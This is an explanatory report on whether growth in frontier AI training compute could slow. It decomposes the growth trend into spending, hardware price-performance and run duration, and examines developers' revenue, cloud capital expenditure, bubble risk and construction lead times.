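# How the growth of AI training compute could slow: investment, hardware, training efficiency and the repurposing of clusters

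## What training compute is, how fast it has grown, and what would count as slowing

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as the multiplication of two numbers. The largest models of the mid-2020s took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The training compute of frontier models, those trained with the most compute at the time of their release, has grown four- to fivefold a year since about 2018. Many forecasts of AI's abilities and electricity demand assume that this growth will continue.

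A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training sets their values. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), it tries tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that succeeded. Training compute covers both. It excludes inference, which is running the finished model to answer users or do tasks, and experiments, which test ideas before a developer commits to a large run. Experiments also take a good deal of compute. Sholto Douglas, an RL researcher at Anthropic quoted in the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, regards them as essential before a long and costly pretraining run.

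All this work runs on AI chips that a developer networks into a cluster, so that they can share one job. A cluster's speed is its number of operations per second, FLOP/s, and the compute of a run follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice, often about 40 per cent. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, says that xAI trained its models Grok 3 and Grok 4 on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at Colossus, its cluster in Memphis. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.6 million seconds. EPRI estimates that training Grok 3 took roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

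### Why developers buy more compute

Developers buy compute because it improves models fairly predictably. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, size and data. In the usual form, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error that training can still remove by about the same fraction. A developer who wants steady progress therefore has to increase compute exponentially.

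Customers pay for performance on tasks, which tracks compute more loosely than prediction error does. *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, examines GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. Across many different models, training compute statistically accounts for a little under half of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.45), and a tenfold increase in compute has recently been associated with a gain of about 14 per cent. The report also disputes the claim that scaling is "hitting a wall". It finds little public evidence that the scaling laws have broken down, and it finds that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the first models known to exceed the scale of GPT-4, scored about where the trend predicted. It does accept that the money, data, power and chips for each further increase in scale are harder to supply. Most of the case for a slowdown rests on this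 difficulty, because scaling laws describe what more compute would achieve but not whether anyone can or will provide it.

### The trend since 2018

The standard estimate comes from Sevilla and Roldán's 2024 analysis for Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps the main public database of AI models. They fitted exponential curves to the training compute of models released up to May 2024 that ranked among the ten largest at release. Training compute grew 4.2x a year after 2018 (90 per cent interval 3.6x to 4.9x), more slowly than before. For language models alone, they found growth of about 5x a year from mid-2020, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, still gives 5x a year since 2020.

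The fitted growth rate depends on which systems are included. Sevilla and Roldán left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games of Go. Including them lowers the later growth rate to 3.3x. Leaving them out was reasonable in 2024, when pretraining dominated, but it looks a little harder to justify now that developers put more and more compute into RL, where a model also generates much of its own training material.

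The table sets the best-known runs against a line that passes through GPT-4 and rises 4.2x a year.

| Model (developer) | Release | Estimated training compute, FLOP | 4.2x-a-year line, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
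| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | about 10²⁷, unconfirmed | 3 × 10²⁷ |

The line fits the models up to Grok 4 well, with none off by more than about a third. Only the last row is doubtful.

### Whether the largest runs are still on trend

September 2026 is three and a half years after GPT-4. At 4.2x a year, compute should have risen by a factor of 4.2^3.5, or about 150, so a training run on trend would use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The ends of the 90 per cent interval for the growth rate give 1.8 × 10²⁷ and 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

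No run of that size is on the public record. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known training run, and the estimates for newer models are all weak. In October the New York Times put GPT-6 Astra at "nearly an octillion" calculations, or just under 10²⁷. This figure comes second-hand from *AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026). If that count is right, OpenAI's largest runs have grown about 3.1x a year since GPT-4, and Astra is about nine months behind the trend line. But the newspaper's method is unclear, the count may leave out RL, and another developer may have done a larger run.

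Two estimates from the online forum LessWrong point to a similar size. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model nicknamed Spud at about 10²⁷ FLOP each. It calculates that 300 megawatts can power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, and that either group has a peak speed of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for 8-bit calculations. Three months at 40 per cent utilisation then gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same figure for a 2026 model, probably Mythos 5, and projects 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028, a rise of 15x in about two years. For a model from the first half of 2026, 1.3 × 10²⁷ is only slightly under the line. But the commenter assumed the 300 megawatts, and an estimate based on how much hardware a company would plausibly devote to its largest run cannot show whether the company has begun to devote less.

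When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI has sometimes estimated a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This method could also miss a slowdown, because the estimate would be too high if better training methods had let the company reach those scores with less compute.

Hardware alone would not rule out an on-trend run. Epoch AI's dashboard rates Colossus 2, the successor to the Memphis cluster, as equal to 1.5 million H100s. If every chip there worked on one job for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. However, the site was smaller when developers trained the models released by September, and no public evidence shows that its owner has used it in this way. Growth in the largest runs could therefore have slowed since mid-2025, but there is too little public information to confirm this or rule it out.

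### Taking the trend apart

Two products describe the same quantity from different sides, and each of the possible interruptions acts on a particular term. The cost product starts from money:

training compute = cluster spending × price-performance × duration

Spending is in dollars, price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, and duration is in seconds. If utilisation stays constant, annual growth of 2.4x in spending, 1.4x in price-performance and 1.26x in duration multiplies to 2.4 × 1.4 × 1.26 ≈ 4.2x growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, spending accounts for about 60 per cent of the growth, price-performance for a little under a quarter and duration for the remaining sixth. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) likewise identifies larger quantities of hardware as the most significant driver since 2018.

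The close match with 4.2 is partly luck, because the three rates come from different datasets. The spending figure is from Cottier and colleagues (2024), as EPRI reports it. The duration figure covers notable models since 2010. For frontier models since 2018, EPRI gives growth of around 50 per cent a year, which would raise the product to 5.0. Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs, though runs cannot lengthen indefinitely. The price-performance figure of 1.4x lies between the 1.3x average in *AI in 2030* and the 1.49x on the November dashboard for the period since 2023.

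The cost of a training run is different from the price of the cluster. It covers only the part of the chips' working life that the run uses, so a longer run on the same cluster costs more. Multiplying the cost of a run by its duration therefore counts the time twice. EPRI notes that the two kinds of cost have grown at similar rates, which is why 2.4x can be used in the product.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides a check on these figures. It compiles data on 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, using company announcements, supercomputer rankings and Epoch AI's model database. Each system had at least 1 per cent of the speed of the leading system when it started up. The paper fits trends to the 57 systems that had ranked in the world's top ten. Their speed grew 2.5x a year, as the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6x. Hardware cost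 grew 1.9x a year and power demand 2.0x. The series ends with Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts. If the same rates continued to 2030, the leading system would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power.

Hardware cost grew 1.9x a year, well below 2.4x. Pilz and colleagues attribute the gap to longer runs and research staff pay, which the 2.4x includes and a hardware price does not. On that reading, 2.4x is too high for the spending term. Their figure of 2.5x a year for growth in speed appears too low by a similar margin, since multiplying it by their 1.4x for duration gives only 3.5x a year for training compute. When they count only companies' systems and rate each chip at its fastest number format, speed grows 3.0x a year, which makes up the shortfall by raising the product to 4.2x.

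Some of the measured growth in training compute comes from a switch to less precise arithmetic. Developers have moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster, and estimates of training compute count all operations equally, whatever the length of the numbers. Developers cannot repeat this switch many times.

The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Its authors expect their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost in nine cases out of ten. The dataset is better evidence for rates of growth than for the size of any one system.

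The capacity product starts from the machines that already exist:

training compute = installed compute × share given to the largest run × duration

Installed compute means all the AI chips in operation, at a company or worldwide. *AI in 2030* puts worldwide growth at 2.3x a year and estimates that a single frontier run occupies about 2.5 per cent of the total while it lasts. If the largest run's compute grows 4.2x a year and its duration 1.26x, its share of installed compute has to grow by 4.2 / (2.3 × 1.26), or about 1.45x a year, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute for all purposes at the end of 2025. A share that starts at 2.5 per cent and grows 1.45x a year reaches the middle of that range in a little over four years. A developer of that relative size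 would then have no compute left to shift into its largest run. The number of chips used in that run could keep growing faster than the world's stock only if the company kept taking a larger share of the stock, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing.

The share can be split further into the part of installed compute that goes to training and the part of training compute that goes to the largest run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates the second part from Epoch AI's database. GPT-3 accounted for 46 per cent of the compute used to train all the models recorded for 2020, and Google's Minerva, the largest model of 2022, accounted for 15 per cent of that year's total. Apart from one outlier, the yearly values fall between 10 and 50 per cent. Swings of that size can change the size of the largest run severalfold even if the number of chips stays the same.

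If investment stops rising, the spending term flattens, and installed compute then flattens too as deliveries decline. A hardware breakthrough raises price-performance, which by itself makes training compute grow faster. It can interrupt growth only through spending, if buyers delay orders while they wait for the new machines or buy machines better suited to inference than training. Moving clusters to other work lowers the share used for training without changing installed compute. A breakthrough in training efficiency reduces the number of operations needed for a given result. It isn't a term in either product, but it changes how much compute developers want. Whether it slows the growth of training compute depends on how they respond: they may cut spending or the share used for training, or they may keep both and train a better model.

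### Three things that can slow, and two ways of slowing

EPRI expects that growth of 4x a year will almost certainly end by the 2030s, because costs and power needs that roughly double each year would grow a thousandfold in a decade. Very few people would dispute that this growth will end, but they disagree about when, in some cases because they have different quantities in mind.

The 4.2x trend is for the largest single training run, not for installed compute. By one measure, growth in installed compute has already slowed, with no visible effect on the largest run. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing roughly 6x a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Grok 3 and Grok 4 came out in the slower period and were still on trend. A run that uses a few per cent of the world's chips can grow faster than the total stock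 for some years.

Capabilities are a third quantity, and they have kept rising even though the largest known training run, Grok 4, dates from July 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering). For models without that training, the rate is 6 points a year. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, but Transformer reports that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The largest run could therefore stop growing while users continued to see progress, at least for a time. It is also possible that runs will keep getting larger but bring disappointing gains.

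A temporary setback affects training compute differently from a lasting fall in its growth rate. Suppose the largest run stays the same size for one year and then grows 4.2x a year again. Every later run is 4.2 times smaller than it would have been, which amounts to a delay of exactly one year. That gap closes if the delayed cluster is finished and the next run is as large as originally planned. Now suppose growth falls permanently from 4.2x to 2.5x a year. The shortfall is only 1.7x after one year, but it reaches 8x after four, and the delay lengthens by more than four months each year. The lower rate looks like the smaller problem in the first year or two, but it matters far more than the lost year for a forecast of 2030.

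Telling them apart takes a long run of data. When Sevilla and Roldán restricted their sample of notable models to the 27 months from February 2022 to May 2024, they estimated a growth rate of 4.4x, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5x to 11.8x, which includes both very slow and very fast growth. Even for the change around 2018, which was followed by years of further models, the interval for the date runs from October 2016 to August 2019. The gap between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra is 14 months, about half the length of the 27-month sample.

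## Investment: whether revenue and capital can keep paying for larger runs

Most of the growth in training compute comes from developers spending more, because hardware alone improves too slowly to sustain it. Investment is therefore the most direct of the four routes to a slowdown, since the trend would be interrupted if budgets stopped rising, even without new inventions or changes in how models are trained.

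### What happens when spending stops rising

Nesov (2025), in the LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates growth from the speed of training clusters. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, with a combined peak speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Nesov expected the company's site at Abilene, Texas, to hold 400,000 to 500,000 newer Blackwell chips in 2026 and reach 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is roughly 160x in four years, or 3.55x a year. This rate is lower than 4.2x because it leaves out the lengthening of training runs. From the 100,000-chip clusters of 2024 to Abilene, the cost of a system rises from $4–5 billion to $22–28 billion, or 2.35x a year, and price-performance improves about 1.4x a year.

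If spending stays flat, the computing speed of training systems grows only 1.4x a year. A tenfold increase then takes almost seven years, compared with 22 months at 3.55x a year. Nesov projects that training systems will become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase at 1.4x a year would take 22 years.

He expects spending to level off because training systems would become too expensive. If costs grew 2.35x a year, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he calls "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030. He thinks nobody will pay the latter unless AI has become far more capable by then. The 2030 figure depends heavily on the growth rate. At the 1.9x a year that Pilz and colleagues found for hardware cost, it would be $330 billion, from the same starting point of about $25 billion.

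Several readers replied that growth would not fall all the way to 1.4x, at least at first. Nvidia's prices include a large profit, which weaker demand would reduce. One commenter estimated that data centres would become 30 to 60 per cent cheaper if most of that profit disappeared, so a fixed budget would buy 1.4 to 2.5 times as much compute. If prices took three years to fall, compute growth would be about 1.6x to 1.9x a year during those years and then 1.4x. Nesov accepted that the saving could be about 60 per cent, but said that it can happen only once and would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Google, which designs its own chips, already gets part of this saving.

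Another commenter estimated growth from the supply of chips. If factories raise their output of AI chips 1.3x a year and each chip improves 1.2x a year, the available compute grows 1.56x a year, and a tenfold increase takes about five years. This is faster than Nesov's estimate but still a severe slowdown. Growth could also slow more sharply than he calculates, since chipmakers pay for research out of sales, and a flat market would leave them less money to develop the next generation of chips.

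### What an investor has to believe

A company that pays for a larger run is betting that more training compute will produce a better model and that customers will pay more for it. It also has to keep enough of that revenue even if competitors force prices down.

The link between compute and better models has the firmest support, because scaling laws have held across many orders of magnitude. Nesov raises two doubts about how much further they will be useful, the first of which is whether there will be enough data. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. This saves compute but requires more data. Nesov estimates that a very sparse model of this kind trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about what a $140 billion system could perform, would ideally learn from 1,400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The largest datasets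 that developers had disclosed by early 2025 held around 40 trillion. Developers can repeat data, but the benefit falls off after about five repetitions. Epoch AI, in *AI in 2030*, accepts that public human-written text may run out before 2030 and expects images, video and model-generated data to fill the gap.

Nesov's other doubt is that RL may mostly draw out abilities that a model already has from pretraining. He cites an experiment in which models trained with RL did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the same models without RL overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This matters less commercially than it may appear, because customers usually want the first answer to be right. Benchmark scores have risen faster since the first reasoning models, which is also evidence against Nesov's doubt, though it doesn't settle how far RL will scale.

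### Whether better models earn more

In 2025, the premise that revenue and capital can keep paying for larger runs rested mainly on extrapolation. *AI in 2030* put growth in frontier training costs at 2.5x a year, close to Cottier and colleagues' 2.4x, and growth in leading developers' revenue at 2x to 3x. If revenue grows 3x a year and training costs grow 2.5x, training takes a falling share of revenue. If revenue growth drops below about 2.4x, that share rises, and investors or lenders have to cover more of the bill.

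The main expense for now is the cluster, which costs far more than a single run and has to be paid for before the run begins. *AI in 2030* puts the compute cost of a frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If that cost grows 2.5x a year, a $300 million run in 2025 becomes a $29 billion run in 2030. Large developers could afford that if their revenue reached the hundreds of billions that the report projects. The cluster also earns money after the run, from inference and other work, so the investment depends on total demand for compute and not just on what one model brings in.

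Anthropic's accounts provide the best evidence that revenue can catch up with the compute bill. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), which summarises the company's prospectus, reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from fewer than 1,000. The company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, faster than the training-cost trend, but fell from about 200 per cent of revenue to 55 per cent. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of the net loss came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments as the company's valuation rose.

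OpenAI's costs are much further ahead of its revenue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites press reports of an investor presentation, which put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and the operating loss at $10.9 billion. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion for the loss. The reports do not explain the difference.

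| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI (unaudited, from press reports) | Anthropic (company's quarterly figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 50% | about 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Operating costs (revenue plus loss) | about $21 billion, using the lower loss | about $17.5 billion |
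| Growth in those costs on the previous quarter | about 25% | about 65% |

The revenue figures are not strictly comparable. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of these sales. The article also reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, but Anthropic's costs grew faster than its revenue in the third quarter, and it went from an operating profit of almost $1 billion in the second quarter to a loss in the third.

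Run rates need more caution than quarterly results because they scale up the revenue of a short recent period, often a month, to a full year. In October OpenAI gave its run rate as about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. The quarterly figure supports the lower number. If OpenAI earned $10 billion in a quarter in which sales were growing at a steady 50 per cent, revenue in the final month would have been about $3.8 billion, or $45 billion at an annual rate.

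OpenAI expects to need outside money for some time. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), citing people familiar with the company's finances, reports that it is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80 per cent more than an earlier figure, and $40 billion in 2027. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) adds, from the same unaudited source, that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026) reports that the company raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as the first part of a round that could total $20 billion. The full $20 billion would cover about six months of the burn expected for 2027.

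### Whether the largest spender keeps the gain

Revenue can grow across the industry without rewarding the company that pays for the largest run. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that its advantage over developers with small budgets will eventually shrink. In their model, two developers start with the same training budget of $1,000. One never raises its budget, and the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware, at 1.4x a year, and from better training methods, at 2.8x. The error of each developer's model follows a scaling law:

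error = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

C is effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), L₀ is the error that no amount of training can remove, and A and α are fitted constants, with α at 0.155. The poorer developer's effective compute grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92x a year. The richer developer's grows 3.92 × 3.57 ≈ 14x. If both start with effective compute C₀, the gap between their errors after t years is

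gap = A × C₀^(−α) × [3.92^(−αt) − 14^(−αt)]

The richer developer's lead peaks after about 3.3 years, at 24 per cent of the removable error both started with. It then shrinks as both models approach L₀, falling to 10 per cent after ten years, even though the richer developer is by then spending about 340,000 times as much. The timing depends on the scaling law. With an older estimate of 0.057 for α, the lead peaks after about ten years.

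In an appendix, Gundlach and colleagues assume that the leader's compute growth slows or stops after five years, and they find that the gap hardly changes. If that is right, a leading developer could stop raising its training budget and lose little of its lead.

A rival with a permanent budget of $1,000 is an extreme case. Suppose instead that a rival always trains with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods. Its removable error is then always 43 per cent higher than the leader's, because 10^0.155 is about 1.43. The absolute difference between the two models still declines, because the leader's removable error is shrinking.

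But customers may care about small differences in error. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes it only 13 per cent of the time. Gundlach and colleagues also find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with several steps. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use its models to write software and handle office work, where long tasks are common. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their scaling law describes the prediction of a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether the result holds when models learn from RL or from data they generate themselves, and they note that small advantages can decide contests between competitors.

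The model also favours the poorer developer by assuming that both sides use the same training methods. A company that keeps its best methods secret would hold its lead for longer. The paper's data show that models costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens have closed much of the gap with the best models at any price on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But when the authors use model size as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looks constant or even seems to widen, a result they call inconclusive.

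The market in 2026 gives the leader only limited protection from competition. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales within the year, partly because of its coding tool, and in October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS. Cheap models from rivals such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek add to the pressure. The leader's protection is the weakest of the investor's three premises, but that doesn't mean spending will fall soon. A developer that fears being overtaken may buy more compute to defend its revenue, even when competition lowers the return.

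### Where the money comes from

Cloud companies own much of the hardware and rent it to developers under long contracts, so their capital expenditure (capex) indicates how much compute the industry is buying, though it also covers buildings, power equipment and ordinary cloud servers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a commentator's tally of company results, puts the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent on a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, about 77 per cent more than in 2025.

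The $140 billion training system that Nesov projects for 2028 would cost almost two-thirds of the $220 billion that Amazon, the largest spender, plans to invest across its whole business in 2026. The $770 billion system he projects for 2030 would cost more than all four companies together plan to spend this year.

The plans also imply a pause in quarterly growth. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves at most about $225 billion for the fourth quarter, 7 per cent more than in the third. Late deliveries from other companies explain part of this, as they led Microsoft to lower its plan by $5 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America estimates capex of up to $1,163 billion and a negative cash flow of about $163 billion for 2027. Spending would grow about 1.6x if the estimate covers the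 same four companies, and less if it covers more.

Until recently these companies could pay for their data centres out of profits, and Microsoft largely still can. Others now spend more than they take in. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has had negative free cash flow (the cash left after operating costs and capex) for two quarters in a row, and that Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion over the past year. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. That equals about two-fifths of what the first four spent on capex in the same months, although the bond total includes Oracle and the capex total doesn't. Meta plans to raise nearly $100 billion by selling shares.

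Some of the money comes from companies that sell the hardware. Nvidia agreed to buy $3 billion of Meta's shares, and together with AMD and Broadcom it indicated interest in up to $5 billion. This is a minor source, at about a twentieth of Meta's total. Amazon and Google have closer ties to Anthropic, since they invest in it, sell it computing power and resell its models. A supplier's investment can come back to it as revenue, so some of the growth in cloud sales is weak evidence of demand from the wider economy. Google's cloud revenue doubled in the third quarter and revenue from Microsoft's cloud service Azure rose 48 per cent, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, but the totals do not separate AI developers from other customers.

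Developers have in turn promised to rent large amounts of compute. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments came to $518 billion in September and that it largely cannot cancel them. A month later, Parekh counted about $800 billion of commitments in the public prospectus. The September figure alone equals more than seven years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

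### Capital spending against training costs

Capex growth of 77 per cent in a year is very fast for spending on this scale, but frontier training costs have grown faster, at 2.4x a year. If both rates continued, the cost of the largest run relative to capex would grow about 1.36x a year (2.4 / 1.77) and more than triple in four years. The largest run's share of AI compute is still small enough to allow that, but the run would have to take compute from inference, experiments and other customers, all of which are also growing.

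If the largest run instead keeps a constant share of spending, its compute grows with the budget. The table multiplies several rates of spending growth by price-performance growth of 1.4x a year. The last column also multiplies by 1.26x a year, the past contribution from longer runs.

| Growth in spending | Example | Growth in compute, run length constant | Growth in compute, runs still lengthening |
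|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4x | past trend in training costs | 3.4x | 4.2x |
| 1.77x | capex of the four companies in 2026 | 2.5x | 3.1x |
| 1.6x | Bank of America's upper estimate for 2027 | 2.2x | 2.8x |
| 1.15x | quarterly capex stays at its third-quarter level through 2027 | 1.6x | 2.0x |
| 1.0x | annual capex stays flat | 1.4x | 1.8x |

The 2.5x for 2026 matches the rate at which the computing power of newly sold chips has grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. OpenAI's reported plans suggest that its spending will grow at a similar rate. It expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion in 2026. If revenue roughly equals the cash that customers pay, adding the expected cash burn gives total spending of $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027, an increase of 1.8x. This is a rough calculation from unaudited forecasts, and OpenAI could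 still give its largest run a bigger share. But without such a shift, neither its plans nor the big companies' capex would support growth of 4.2x a year. The trend can therefore slow while spending is still rising fast.

### Whether the boom breaks

Epoch AI expects investment to continue. Its *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), a summary of *AI in 2030*, found little sign that developers were about to stop investing. It projected that a frontier training cluster would cost over $100 billion by 2030, and that revenue could justify this if it continued on its recent trend. Google DeepMind, a large buyer of compute, commissioned the work. The revenue trend has held up well. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate, though most of it is already committed to inference, staff and existing contracts.

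*AI in 2030* adds that chipmakers' and developers' plans were consistent with further scaling until at least 2028, and that AI would be worth trillions of dollars if it raised productivity across the economy. It cites a simplified economic model in which one sufficiently large training run could automate all work, and the best level of investment quickly exceeds a tenth of world output. The assumption about automation is very strong, but the result shows why someone who expects such automation would not consider hundreds of billions of dollars excessive.

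People who see a bubble point mostly to the financing. By October 2026 investors' unease about debt had led to a worldwide sell-off in AI and technology shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. Landymore writes that OpenAI's lower run rate fed speculation about a bubble. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had just borrowed $40 billion for AI chips, said that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies with no substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He stands to gain from his competitors' troubles, but his claim fits the wider unease. In early December The Information also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rents for chips.

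Falling share prices have not yet changed the largest companies' plans. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 per cent in the first session after its results, but the company still expects to spend $195–205 billion in 2026. Contracts that developers cannot cancel also make a sudden stop less likely in the next year or two, but they would make a later one worse. A developer whose revenue fell short would still owe the money, and a cloud company that had borrowed to build for it could be left with the hardware and the debt. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors may also release money in stages, waiting for returns before each increase. This would produce a gradual slowdown.

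The telecoms boom of the late 1990s shows that assets can stay in use after the investors who funded them lose their money. Companies borrowed heavily to lay far more fibre-optic cable than their customers then needed. Global Crossing, which owned one of the largest international networks, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Singapore Technologies Telemedia later bought a majority stake for $250 million. The original shareholders lost everything and lenders lost most of their money, but the cables kept working, and new owners could sell capacity cheaply because they had paid so little for them.

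AI clusters would also remain usable if their owners went bankrupt. A developer with cash could rent them at low prices, and because the largest run uses a small share of the world's chips, the largest runs could keep growing for a while after chip purchases stopped. But AI chips become outdated much faster than fibre, which can stay in use for decades. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, a new chip after five years offers more than five times as much speed per dollar as the old one. Cheap second-hand compute could soften the effect of a collapse in investment for a few years, but after that the largest runs could keep growing only if someone started buying chips again.

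## Delays: construction, chips, power and deliberate pauses in training

Even a developer with plenty of money has to wait for a building, a power supply and chips, and each takes longer to obtain as the order gets larger. Developers can also hold back their own training, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. Both kinds of delay can make the largest runs grow more slowly than budgets would allow.

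### Lead times and staged investment

A lead time is the time between deciding on an investment in compute and using its result. Epoch AI's 2025 essay on lead times starts with uncertainty about returns. A thousandfold increase in a developer's compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for a tenfold increase and see what the new model earns on the market before deciding on the next one. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

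How long each wait lasts depends on what the money has to buy.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
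| Pay for a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies let customers reserve hundreds of chips within days, but Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to one of its clusters. For still larger orders, developers have to wait for builders and utilities, and eventually for the chip industry to expand. The machines for upgrading a chip factory come largely from the Dutch company ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver them. A new factory takes about three years to build, and permits can add several more. Epoch AI's rule is that each tenfold increase in spending adds roughly a year to the lead time, which rises by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion.

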